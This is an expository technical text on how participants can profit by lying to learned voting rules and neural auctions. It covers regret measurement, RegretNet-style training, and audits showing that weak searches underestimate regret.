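Vorobeychik thinks researchers overstate the difference between hostile and self-interested opponents. He argues that maximising error was only a convenient stand-in for what attackers want, and that it has worked well. He adds that adversarial training can use altered inputs from any source, including a model of how people behave. The second argument is correct, and Ehrenberg and colleagues do much the same. But better examples don't restore the missing term, and the school still stopped at 70 even though it had perfect records of how families behaved.

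To include the missing term, a designer has to know how the response changes with the model, and a threat model can provide this. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) shows how to calculate this change from the opponent's objective. Suppose a rule gives a feature the weight $\theta$, and an applicant who exaggerates that feature by $r$ gains $\theta r$ but loses $r^2/2$. The best exaggeration is $r = \theta$, so $dr/d\theta$ is 1, which the designer can put into the equation above. If the designer is wrong about what the applicant loses, the correction will be wrong too.

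Some situations involve both kinds of opponent. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) starts with data that have already responded to the model, computes a harmful alteration of each point, and takes a gradient step on the altered data. The method handles these alterations as adversarial training does, but it treats the population's response as fixed at each step, so its target is a stable model rather than an optimal one.

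Voters cast false ballots to benefit themselves, not to maximise the learned voting rule's loss, which would usually mean making social welfare as low as possible. Danskin's theorem therefore doesn't justify a designer's treating false ballots as fixed when training the rule, however well the attack finds ballots that benefit the voters.

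## Searching for profitable false ballots in a learned voting rule

To search a voting network for profitable false ballots, one first has to know how its input encodes a ballot. Anil and Bao write each candidate as a row of zeros with a single 1, in a different position for each candidate. With four candidates, b is 0100, and the ballot a, c, d, b becomes 1000 0010 0001 0100. Their networks often learned better from this code than from numbering the candidates 1 to 4, which implies that candidate 4 is more than candidate 1.

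### Treating voters and candidates alike

A plain network has separate input positions for each voter, so it can learn to give the voter in the first position more influence. Anil and Bao used designs that prevent this. One of them, DeepSets, processes each ballot separately with the same small network, pools the results (for example by adding them up), and uses a second network to pick the winner from the total. The order of the ballots doesn't affect the sum, so the rule has to treat voters alike, a property called anonymity. The design also accepts any number of voters. After training on elections with up to 99 voters, DeepSets still picked the Borda winner in 95 per cent of elections with 150 to 199 voters.

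Anil and Bao's networks do not guarantee neutrality, the equal treatment of candidates, because the code gives each candidate its own position. Rearranging the input would have guaranteed neutrality but lost anonymity. Li and colleagues, who train their network against strategic voters, get both properties from a graph in which voters and candidates are points and the lines between them carry the voters' preferences. The network applies the same calculation to every point of the same kind.

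According to An and Du, *DeepVoting* (Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) gives its network a summary of the ballots, using quantities taken from points systems like Borda's, so the network can be much smaller. The network outputs each candidate's probability of winning, so small changes to the network change the outcome smoothly. The team started with a network that imitated a known rule, then used this smoothness to adjust it and reduce the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by not voting.

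### Copying a rule or maximising welfare

Some good voting rules are slow to compute, and a network can approximate them quickly. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible, and finding that ranking is NP-hard. The best network that Anil and Bao trained picked the Kemeny winner in 94 per cent of artificial elections with up to ten candidates, against 76 per cent for a plain network. It scored 98 to 100 per cent on real rankings of sushi, films and puzzles. The remaining errors are probably in close elections, where a false ballot can change the winner.

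When the goal is the highest sum of utilities, theory already supplies the best rule on average. It is a points system in which each place on the ballot is worth the average utility of the candidates whom voters put there. One of the networks picked the candidate with the highest sum in 69 per cent of elections, this rule in 65 and Borda's in 56. (The theoretical rule can score lower because it maximises expected welfare and not the number of correct picks.)

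The false ballot that worked in the Borda example gains the voter nothing under this rule. If each voter's utilities for four candidates add up to 1, and every way of dividing them is equally likely, the average utilities for first to last choice are 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. Rescaled to run from 3 to 0 like Borda's points, they become 3, 1.36, 0.55 and 0. With honest ballots, b beats a by 7.36 to 5.73. If the third voter puts b last, b still wins by 6 to 5.73. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that other profiles must still be manipulable.

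A points system is also easier to inspect, since it has only four numbers and the network has ten million. *Optimizing Voting Rules for Social Welfare and Beyond*, by Armstrong, Kabra and Mattei, presents software that finds the best points system for a target the user chooses. A network is more useful when no formula for the best rule exists, as with the welfare measure that Anil and Bao call egalitarian, which also includes equality between voters. On that measure, the networks picked the best candidate in 65 or 66 per cent of elections, compared with 58 per cent for Borda's rule.

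### Right winners, broken principles

A network can copy a voting rule accurately without sharing the rule's properties. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained three types of network to copy plurality, Borda's rule and Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests. They tested each network on 400 random profiles. To test neutrality, they renamed the candidates in 50 random ways and checked whether the winner's name changed accordingly. A single failure among the 50 counted as a violation.

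One network copied plurality with an error rate of 4.6 per cent but violated neutrality on 19.5 per cent of profiles, although plurality never does. Part of this difference comes from the tests, since a profile passes the neutrality test only if the network gives 50 consistent answers, while accuracy requires one correct answer. Randomly scattered errors at the 4.6 per cent rate would violate neutrality on roughly half of the profiles, even allowing for elections with very few candidates, so the errors seem to cluster on certain profiles. Someone can exploit such a network without casting a false ballot. An official who decides which candidate is number 1 may be able to change the winner, and if the network also lacks anonymity, an official who decides the order of the ballots may be able to do the same.

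The usual remedy, adding training examples with the candidates or voters renamed, worked no better than adding the same number of new random elections. It did reduce the data needed, since renamed copies could replace 90 per cent of the examples with little loss of accuracy for two of the three types of network.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou got better results by running the network on every renaming of the candidates (at most 120 with five candidates), translating the answers back and averaging them, which guarantees neutrality. Doing the same for voters is infeasible because 55 voters have about $10^{73}$ possible orders, so the network's design has to ensure anonymity. They also stopped training networks to copy known rules and instead trained them directly to satisfy the principles. The table gives the percentage of random profiles on which a rule passed each test.

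| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 37.2 |
| Instant runoff | 100 | 100 | 94.8 | 28.2 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Plain network | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 39.5 |
| Anonymous network | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 41.8 |
| Anonymous network with averaging | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 41.2 |

Under the Condorcet test, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head should win. Stable Voting is a recent rule based on the margins of head-to-head wins. The last network does nearly as well as Stable Voting on these tests. It is also a new rule, since it gives a different result from each known rule it was compared with on at least 9 per cent of profiles.

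The independence test is the most closely related to gaming. A rule passes if no losing candidate can overtake a winner while every voter keeps those two in the same order. The Borda example fails because the third voter ranks a above b on both ballots, yet the winner changes from b to a. But all voters can reorder their ballots at once in this test, whether or not anyone gains, so it is a poor measure of how easily one voter can profit. Borda's rule passes more often than instant runoff, although it is easier to exploit. Hornischer and Terzopoulou leave the link between manipulation and adversarial attacks to future work.

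### Trying every ballot

With few candidates, the search can be complete. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, use a procedure that works for any rule, including a network:

1. Fix the other voters' ballots and a way of breaking ties.
2. Run the rule on the voter's honest ballot and record what the outcome is worth to that voter.
3. Run the rule on every other ballot the voter could cast.
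4. Subtract the honest value from the best value found. The result is the voter's regret at this profile.

Even with seven candidates, trying every ranking one voter could submit takes only 5,040 runs, which a network can process in one batch. A designer can also check every profile in a tiny election. With three voters and four candidates, there are only 2,600 profiles if the rule ignores the order of the ballots, and any false ballot turns one of these profiles into another. With eleven voters and five candidates, there are about $3 \times 10^{15}$, so the designer has to sample profiles instead. If a tenth of 10,000 sampled profiles are manipulable, the estimated share of manipulable profiles has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

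Many networks output probabilities, and then the quality of the search matters more. Let the Borda example choose its winner at random, giving candidate $j$ with $s_j$ points the probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}+e^{s_c}+e^{s_d}}$$

This is the softmax function at temperature 1. (At a different temperature, it would first divide all the points by that temperature.) The other two voters still report b, a, c, d, and the third voter now has utilities of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 for a, b, c and d.

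| Third voter's ballot | Points for a, b, c, d | Chances of a, b, c, d (%) | Expected utility | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (honest) | 7, 8, 3, 0 | 26.8, 72.7, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.705 | |
| a, c, b, d | 7, 7, 4, 0 | 48.8, 48.8, 2.4, 0.0 | 0.785 | 0.080 |
| a, c, d, b | 7, 6, 4, 1 | 70.4, 25.9, 3.5, 0.2 | 0.867 | 0.162 |
| a, d, c, b | 7, 6, 3, 2 | 71.8, 26.4, 1.3, 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.174 |

The best of all 24 ballots puts d, the voter's least favourite candidate, second. The voter must give 2 points to whoever is second, and giving them to d does the least harm because d has no points from anyone else. Under the ordinary Borda rule, the last two ballots are equally good, since both elect a.

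A search that allows only two swaps of neighbouring candidates stops at the ballot a, c, d, b and gives a regret of 0.162, about 7 per cent too low. A search that allows three swaps finds the best ballot. The error is small here, but it has no general bound.

### Following the gradient on score ballots

If a rule takes scores instead of rankings, a manipulator can use projected gradient descent to raise their own expected utility. In the softmax example, let the third voter give each candidate any score from 0 to 3, starting from the honest 3, 2, 1 and 0. If $\bar u$ is the voter's current expected utility, the gradient with respect to the score for candidate $j$ is

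$$p_j\,(u_j - \bar u)$$

A higher score for a candidate therefore helps only if that candidate is worth more than the current lottery. At the honest ballot, the four gradients are 0.079, $-0.076$, $-0.002$ and $-0.0002$. Candidate a already has the maximum score, so the attack only lowers the others. It reaches the ballot 3, 0, 0, 0 after four steps of 0.5, for a gain of 0.184. This is the best possible score ballot here because, with these formulas, every local peak is also the highest one, which may not be true of a trained network.

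If the rule picks the highest scorer, a small change in a score usually leaves the winner the same, so the gradient is zero. A very low temperature has nearly the same effect. The same failure made undefended ballot scanners look robust, and it can be fixed the same way here, by having the manipulator maximise the difference between the raw scores of a and b and ignore the probabilities.

### When the other ballots are unknown

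Both methods assume that the manipulator knows the other ballots. Suppose the third voter isn't sure whether the other two will report b, a, c, d, as before, or b, c, a, d. In the second case, the false ballot a, c, d, b raises the chance of c from 5 to 42 per cent and leaves the voter 0.108 worse off. The false ballot a, d, c, b leaves the voter only 0.006 worse off. If the first case has probability $q$, the first false ballot benefits the voter on average only when $q$ is above 0.40, and the second when it is above about 0.03.

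The voter may not be able to name a single $q$. Surugue and Destercke (2026), in *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, describe several ways a voter can choose a ballot when a poll leaves a range of probabilities open. They study plurality voting, but their criteria also apply here. A pessimistic voter lies only if the lie has no expected loss at any probability in the range. If $q$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, this voter rejects the ballot a, c, d, b, which loses 0.027 on average at $q = 0.3$, and accepts the ballot a, d, c, b, which gains 0.048 on average at the same $q$. An optimistic voter might cast either. Here the lie that is best with full information is also the safer one, but this need not be true under other rules.

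Holliday and colleagues trained a network to choose one voter's ballot. Its input is the voter's utilities and a summary of how everyone else would vote honestly, and its output is a probability for each ballot the voter could cast. During training, they computed which ballots would have been best for the voter in each election and adjusted the network to give those ballots more probability. The voter then casts the ballot with the highest probability. They trained at least 100,000 networks of 26 sizes, covering eight voting methods and elections with 3 to 6 candidates.

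The six kinds of summary were:

- each candidate's number of first places
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the size of every head-to-head win
- the order of those wins by size
- only who beats whom
- only who would win if everyone voted honestly

They measured success as the change in the voter's expected utility, divided by the gap in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates. On this scale, the best lie in the softmax example scores 0.174. They compared each network with an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot and always picks the best reply.

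Knowing which candidates beat which others head-to-head was enough to exploit all eight methods when voters' utilities were independent and uniformly random, or when their rankings clustered around a common one. Knowing the margins as well added little, except under Borda's rule and Black's rule, which uses Borda's when no candidate beats all the others. First-place counts were much less useful. With six candidates, they helped a manipulator under plurality but hardly at all under the other methods.

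Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant methods. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Split Cycle drops the weakest win from every cycle of head-to-head wins and elects whoever is then unbeaten. When the simulation placed voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks failed to profit under these two methods or under Nanson's method, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. Networks did exploit Nanson's method in the other two kinds of election, even though finding a successful lie under it is NP-hard.

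Instant runoff is harder to classify because networks with summary information profited little in absolute terms, but one that knew only who would win if everyone voted honestly still got 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's gain. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, the same information led to a loss or almost no gain. Instant runoff is a greater concern when ballots may leak than when voters see only a poll.

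Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more manipulable with 10, because an even number of voters allows head-to-head ties that one voter can break. Learning to exploit Borda's rule also required smaller networks than learning to exploit Stable Voting. As the number of candidates rose from 3 to 6, the ideal manipulator gained more, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that ideal gain.

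All eight voting methods are hand-written, but the approach needs only a rule's outputs, so a designer could apply it to a learned rule. Failing to find a profitable false ballot would be weak evidence that the rule is safe, as with image attacks, because a larger network or better training might find one. The approach also can't go much beyond six candidates, since the network needs one output for each possible ballot, and six candidates already allow 720. It also assumes that everyone except the manipulator votes honestly.

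### Language models as voters

A language model that has never been trained on a voting rule might also find a profitable false ballot from a description of the rule. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have built a test for this with 600 small elections. Each has five voters and three to five candidates, and uses plurality, Borda's rule, Copeland's rule, instant runoff or approval voting, in which voters tick every candidate they accept. The model is given one voter's true preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule, and must return a ballot for that voter.

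Exhaustive search has already found the voter's best ballot in every election, and in exactly half of the elections no false ballot is profitable. The test can therefore distinguish missed opportunities from needless lies, which a count of false ballots would mix up. In the Borda example, the third voter would miss an opportunity by voting honestly, while the first voter, whose favourite is already winning, would lie needlessly by reporting b, c, a, d. The test also counts near misses, in which a profitable lie exists but the model chooses one that doesn't work.

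The published results so far cover only artificial voters and no language models. A voter who picks a ballot at random finds a profitable lie in 22.0 per cent of the elections that have one, so a language model has to beat that figure to show any skill. Random voters succeed least often under Borda's rule (12.8 per cent) and most often under instant runoff (29.9 per cent). These figures don't show that Borda's rule is safer, because the test includes equal numbers of manipulable elections for every rule, however often they arise, and because random voters' results don't measure how well a voter who can calculate would do.

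The random voter lies needlessly in 92.8 per cent of the elections where no lie would benefit it. This is the share of ballots that differ from the honest one, because the test counts any such ballot as a needless lie, even if it doesn't change the result. A model that swaps its last two candidates by mistake would therefore look as manipulative as one that tries and fails to rig the result. The test also measures the change in welfare, which can help to distinguish harmless mistakes from damaging ones.

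The test also gives each model the same elections under four sets of instructions, which ask it to vote honestly, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honesty matters in elections, or to act as an expert in voting theory. Comparing the answers should help distinguish a model that tries to exploit a rule and fails from one that could exploit it but doesn't.

### Margin of victory

For an image, the smallest change that flips the label measures the distance to the classifier's decision boundary. The voting counterpart is the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots that someone would have to change to get a different winner:

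$$\text{margin}(r) = \min_{r'} \; \#\{i : r_i' \neq r_i\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(r') \neq f(r)$$

This resembles an $\ell_0$ attack, except that the unit is a whole ballot and the attacker may rewrite it completely. In the Borda example the margin is 1.

If the margin is ten ballots, no group of fewer than ten voters can change the winner by lying, so no such group can gain. A small margin, however, does not guarantee that anyone can gain by lying. In a majority vote that ends 2 to 1, the margin is one ballot, but only the two voters who like the result could change it.

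For a points system, a lower limit on the margin is easy to calculate. Under Borda's rule with four candidates, rewriting one ballot can narrow the gap between two candidates by at most 6 points, so a winner who leads every rival by 60 points has a margin of at least 10 ballots. Under instant runoff, computing the margin is NP-hard. For a trained network, there is usually no simple limit on the effect of one ballot, and an attack that changes the winner with 15 ballots shows only that the margin is 15 or less. An and Du suggest a more modest measure for learned rules, based on how often attacks succeed with a limited number of changed votes or a limited coalition.

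### How large a group has to be

In 2008, Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer proved that somewhat more than $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ voters can decide almost any random election in which votes favour no candidate. They also proved that a group that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$ almost never decides a large election of this kind.

Borda's rule shows where the square root comes from. On a random ballot with four candidates, the difference between the points for $a$ and for $b$ has a standard deviation of 1.83. Over 10,000 independent ballots these differences largely cancel, so $a$'s lead over $b$ has a standard deviation of only $1.83 \times \sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 183 points. A group of additional voters who all truly rank $a, b, c, d$ would each add 1 point to that lead by voting honestly. If they instead put $a$ first and take turns over the order of the others, each adds an average of 2 points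 to $a$'s lead over every rival.

| Group size | Leads of b over a that the group can overturn | Leads that it can overturn only by lying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 4% |
| 100 | 73% | 31% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost none |

The last column qualifies the usual reading of these theorems. A group of 1,000 can elect whomever it likes, but its honest ballots would already have put a ahead of b. Under Borda's rule, if every member of a group prefers one candidate to another, each honest ballot gives the preferred candidate at least one point more than the other. So in random elections like these, lying is most useful to groups near the threshold, where honest votes often fall just short.

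Xia showed in 2012 that for most common rules the margin of victory in random elections is almost always proportional to either $\sqrt{n}$ or $n$. Real electorates usually have a favourite, so their margins are usually proportional to $n$. If b gains an average of 0.1 points per voter over each rival, the expected lead with 10,000 voters is 1,000 points, and overturning it takes at least 167 rewritten ballots. With a million voters, the expected lead is 100,000 points, and overturning it takes at least 16,667.

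### How often one voter can gain

Holliday and colleagues note that a single voter can almost never change an election with thousands of voters, which is why they study committees. Mossel and Rácz's lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles covers every rule. For rules that treat candidates alike and have $k \geq 4$ candidates, Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel had already proved a higher bound in 2010:

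$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{10^4\, n^3\, k^{30}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. For 100 voters and four candidates, this is still below $10^{-28}$, so sampling and exhaustive search say far more about a particular network.

The proof shows that many profiles lie on decision boundaries where the regions of three or more winners meet. A boundary between only two winners isn't enough to guarantee a profitable false ballot, as the 2-to-1 majority vote illustrates.

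### Are false ballots as unavoidable as adversarial examples?

Because even rare errors can be close to almost every input in a space with many dimensions, some researchers conclude that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Elections obey a similar law, with each ballot as a dimension. If voters choose their ballots independently and candidate a wins with probability $p$, McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of many independent variables, implies that the average number of ballots one would have to change to elect a is at most

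$$\sqrt{\frac{n \ln(1/p)}{2}}$$

A rule that treats four candidates alike elects each of them in a quarter of uniformly random elections, apart from ties. With 10,000 voters, the number of ballots that must change for candidate a to win is then at most 83 on average, and at most 235 in at least 99 per cent of profiles. These bounds hold for every such rule, including Borda's rule and a network with ten million weights, whatever defence is added.

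Training can loosen this limit for images but not for elections. An image classifier that makes fewer errors has a smaller $p$, and its errors can be further from typical images. A fair voting rule cannot shrink $p$ this way, because a win for candidate $a$ is not an error, and every candidate has to win some of the time. Larger margins require voters who agree with one another more, which makes $p$ tiny for the unpopular candidates, and the designer cannot control how much voters agree.

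The law also doesn't determine whose ballots have to change. Someone who tampers with ballots, like the attacker at the printing company, can pick the most useful ones, which often belong to supporters of the current winner. Under Borda's rule, swapping a and b on a ballot that ranks b first and a last closes the gap by 6 points. A voter who already ranks a first and b second can close it by only 2, and the voters who could close it by 6 don't want to. High-dimensional geometry therefore guarantees that a hostile outsider needs few ballots, but we need the voting theorems to show that some voter has a reason to lie.

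## Measuring what a participant can gain by lying to a learned allocation rule

To measure how much a voter gains from a false ballot, researchers have to assume utilities, and a gain of 0.2 for one voter may not mean the same as 0.2 for another. Bidders in an auction value items in money and pay in money, so their gains from lying are all on one scale, and a designer can compare them with the seller's revenue. Auctions are the best-studied learned allocation rules partly for this reason and partly because theorists often can't determine which auction is best.

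In 1981, Roger Myerson found the single-item auction with the highest expected revenue. If two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, it is a second-price auction (the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid) with a minimum price of 0.5. Nobody has found the best way to sell two items to the same two bidders. Okada and Mikami (2026), in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*, solved a related case, in which every value lies between $c$ and $c+1$ and $c$ is at least 91/15, or about 6.1. Apart from a minimum price for the pair, the best auction gives both items to the bidder with the higher total value, unless each bidder beats the other on a different item by more than 1/3. For values from 0 to 1, they proved that this rule is best only for a seller who must sell both items. That seller earns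 0.786 on average, while one who runs Myerson's auction separately for each item earns 0.833.

Computing the best strategyproof auction is unlikely to be practical in general. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. This holds even with one buyer and many items, or with two items and many buyers, when each item can have many possible values. Designers therefore train networks to find good auctions, and then have to check that bidders would report their values truthfully.

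### Regret in money

Suppose a bidder's value for several items is the sum of the values for each. Let $v_{ij}$ be bidder $i$'s true value for item $j$, $b$ everybody's bids, $z_{ij}(b)$ the probability that $i$ gets item $j$, and $p_i(b)$ what $i$ pays. Utility is value received minus payment:

$$u_i(v_i, b) = \sum_j z_{ij}(b)\, v_{ij} - p_i(b)$$

The formula for regret is the same as for ballots, with bids in place of rankings and the other bidders telling the truth:

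$$\text{regret}_i(v) = \max_{b_i} \; u_i\big(v_i, (b_i, v_{-i})\big) - u_i(v_i, v)$$

The true values $v_i$ appear in both terms, because a false bid changes what the bidder gets and pays but not what the items are worth to them.

Two bidders compete for one item. One has a true value of 0.8, and the rival bids 0.5. The table compares a second-price auction with a mixed rule, under which the winner pays 90% of the rival's bid plus 10% of their own.

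| Bid | Second-price payment | Utility | Mixed-rule payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (true) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.530 | 0.270 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.510 | 0.290 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.501 | 0.299 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second-price rule, every winning bid gives the same utility and every losing bid gives less, so regret is 0. Under the mixed rule, a bid just above 0.5 gives a utility of almost 0.30, so regret is about 0.03.

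Assuming truthful bids also overstates the mixed rule's revenue. If two bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and both bid truthfully, the seller earns 0.367 on average, against 0.333 under the second-price rule. But if each bidder knows only how the other's value is distributed, their best replies to each other are to bid 10/11 of their values, which brings the seller's average revenue back down to 0.333. When regret is large, a revenue figure calculated from truthful bids is unreliable.

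Regret also measures only what one bidder can gain by lying alone in one auction. It excludes gains from collusion, such as the 0.5 that the two bidders in the second-price example could gain between them if the rival agreed to bid nothing. It also excludes gains in later auctions, for which a bidder may accept a loss today to influence the rule that the seller fits to today's bids.

### How RegretNet learns an auction

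*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced RegretNet, which most later work builds on. Its two networks both receive every bidder's bid for every item. The allocation network scores each bidder for each item, including a dummy bidder who stands for leaving the item unsold. A softmax turns each item's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the network can't allocate more of an item than exists. The payment network gives each bidder a fraction between 0 and 1. The bidder pays that fraction of the reported value of what they expect to receive, so truthful bidders never expect to lose money. For example, a bidder who reports 0.8 for an item, gets it with probability 0.5 and has a fraction of 0.6 pays 0.24.

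Training goes through a sample of 640,000 profiles of true values up to 80 times:

1. Take a batch of 128 profiles.
2. For each bidder in each profile, improve a false bid by 25 steps of gradient ascent on that bidder's utility, with the weights and the other bids fixed. (On later passes, the search resumes from the false bids it found before.)
3. Calculate the revenue from truthful bids, and each bidder's average regret from the false bids.
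4. Adjust the weights of both networks slightly to lower the loss given below.
5. After every 100 batches, raise each penalty weight $\lambda_i$ by $\rho$ times bidder $i$'s regret.

The loss is

$$-\text{revenue} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \text{regret}_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \text{regret}_i\Big)^2$$

where $\rho$ starts at 1 and grows during training. If a bidder's regret stays at 0.01 during the first pass, $\lambda_i$ rises by 0.01 fifty times, or 0.5 in total. Regret gets more expensive for as long as it lasts, so training raises revenue at first and reduces regret later.

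Dütting and colleagues tested the finished auction on 10,000 new profiles. For each bidder, they ran 2,000 steps of gradient ascent from each of 1,000 random bids and kept the best result. With one bidder and two items, where the best possible revenue is 0.550, RegretNet earned 0.554 with regret below 0.001. It can exceed the optimum only because its regret isn't zero. With two bidders and two items, it earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction earlier researchers had found by searching families of strategyproof auctions. With two bidders and three items, RegretNet took nine hours and had regret below 0.001, while an older method, linear programming with five possible values per item, took 69 hours and had regret of 0.019.

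### The search for a false bid is an adversarial attack

Step 2 alters a bid in the way PGD alters an image, and Dütting and colleagues remark in a footnote that it has "a flavor of adversarial learning". Unlike an image attacker, who may change every pixel but only slightly, a bidder may change only their own bids, by any amount. The bidder also wants to make a profit rather than cause an error, so the result of the attack is a sum of money.

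The search maximises the bidder's gain, and the loss penalises that same gain. By Danskin's theorem, the designer can therefore treat the false bids as fixed while adjusting the weights, provided the search finds the best false bid or one close to it. The theorem didn't justify this for false ballots with a loss based on social welfare.

Gradient ascent can fail even in the one-item example. Under the mixed rule, utility falls by 0.1 for each unit that a winning bid rises, so a search from the true value of 0.8 correctly moves the bid down. Each step is the slope times a learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, 300 steps lower the bid only to 0.77, for a gain of 0.003, a tenth of the regret. At a rate of 0.1, the bid reaches 0.51 after 29 steps, for a gain of 0.029. The next step brings it level with the rival's bid, and if the rival wins ties, utility drops to zero. The slope there is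 also zero, so the bid stops moving, and a search that records only its last bid finds no gain. A search that starts below 0.5 never moves. Trained networks are smoother than this rule, but they can still have flat regions and steep drops.

### Faster training and larger networks

Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*, replaced the inner search during training with a second network, the misreporter, which takes a profile of true values and outputs a false bid for each bidder. The auction and the misreporter train against each other in their system, ALGnet, and what the misreporter learns from one profile carries over to similar ones. They also dropped RegretNet's growing penalty, which needs retuning for each auction size. When they used the penalty settings for one bidder and two items to train an auction with five bidders and ten items, revenue fell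 by about 30 per cent.

*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) presents RegretFormer, a network whose attention layers weigh each bid against the other bids for the same item and by the same bidder. The designer sets a regret budget as a share of revenue, and training adjusts the penalty until measured regret matches the budget. With three bidders, ten items and a budget of 0.1 per cent, RegretFormer's revenue was 6.12, compared with 5.59 for RegretNet, at similar measured regret.

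Ivanov and colleagues suspected that this gap came from a poor search, because gradients pass through the network under test and some networks may be harder to search than others. So they tested the false bids found against each network on the others. The bids found against RegretNet didn't reveal any extra regret in RegretFormer, and Ivanov and colleagues concluded that the gap was real. But this was a transfer attack, so its failure is only weak evidence for that conclusion.

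### What a better search found

Searching over candidate bids can underestimate regret but cannot overestimate it. As Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, if the candidates include the truthful bid, the best gain found is at least zero and at most the true regret. Their paper audits CITransNet, an auction network by Zhijian Duan and colleagues that takes public information about the bidders and items as well as their bids.

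*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the underestimates are. Its first test swapped the search settings that came with three of the networks, using auctions with three bidders and ten items. The table gives regret in thousandths.

| Search settings | Regret found in RegretNet | Regret found in ALGnet | Regret found in RegretFormer |
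|---|---|---|---|
| RegretFormer's (1 start, 1,000 steps, rate 0.1) | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |
| ALGnet's (300 starts, 300 steps, rate 0.001) | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretNet's (1,000 starts, 2,000 steps, rate 0.1) | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |

No setting was best for every network. Searching with ALGnet's small steps found the least regret in RegretNet and ALGnet, but by far the most in RegretFormer. For ALGnet, the number of steps mattered much more than the number of starts. With 300 starts, measured regret rose from 0.14 thousandths after 100 steps to 4.63 after 1,000, but only to 4.67 after 2,000. Using 1,000 starts with 2,000 steps raised it only to 4.78. A thorough search took 217 hours for five bidders and ten items.

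Their own method first tries a grid of 1,000 possible bids for each item while keeping the bidder's other bids truthful. Ten items need 10,000 trials, whereas trying every combination would need $10^{30}$. The largest gain from changing a single bid is a lower bound on regret, because changing one bid is one of the lies available to the bidder. The method then runs gradient ascent from the set of bids that combines the best false bid for every item, and from sets that each include only one of those false bids and keep the rest truthful. For RegretFormer, it also starts from 80 noisy copies of the combined set, 80 noisy copies of the truthful set, and 80 random sets.

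In small auctions, You and colleagues could check the new method against a search of the full grid. For ALGnet with two bidders and two items, the full search found regret of 0.72 thousandths in 25.5 hours, and the new method found 0.71 in a minute and a half. With five bidders and ten items, the new method matched the full search's result in 1.2 hours instead of 217. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the grid alone gave a lower bound on regret of 2.17 thousandths, which showed that the original search's figure of 1.56 was too low.

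The next table compares each network's original search with the new one, again in thousandths. RegretFormer's budget is 0.1 per cent of revenue except in the last row.

| Network | Bidders, items | Original search | New search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3, 10 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.0 |
| RegretNet | 5, 10 | 4.72 | 5.25 | 1.1 |
| ALGnet | 3, 10 | 1.56 | 4.73 | 3.0 |
| ALGnet | 5, 10 | 2.48 | 5.19 | 2.1 |
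| CITransNet | 2, 5 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6 |
| CITransNet | 3, 10 | 0.24 | 4.82 | 20 |
| RegretFormer | 1, 2 | 1.21 | 1.71 | 1.4 |
| RegretFormer | 2, 2 | 0.59 | 21.65 | 37 |
| RegretFormer | 3, 10 | 5.17 | 365.80 | 71 |
| RegretFormer, 0.01% budget | 2, 2 | 0.04 | 18.31 | 458 |

RegretNet's regret figures hold up under the better search because its designers searched hard for profitable lies. The underestimates are worst for RegretFormer and mostly grow with the number of items. In the two RegretFormer rows for two bidders and two items, tightening the regret budget tenfold cut the regret found by the original search by 93 per cent, but cut the regret found by the better search by only 15 per cent. This is probably because training also used a weak search. Training can then lower measured regret either by removing profitable lies or by making them harder for that search to find, much as gradient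 masking makes an image classifier look more robust than it is.

### What this does to the claimed revenue

For RegretFormer with three bidders and ten items, the claimed revenue is 6.18, or 2.06 per bidder. A regret of 0.366 is about 18 per cent of the average bidder's payment, compared with the quarter of 1 per cent implied by the original search. Bidders with this much to gain from lying can't be expected to tell the truth, so the 6.18 isn't a forecast of what a seller would earn.

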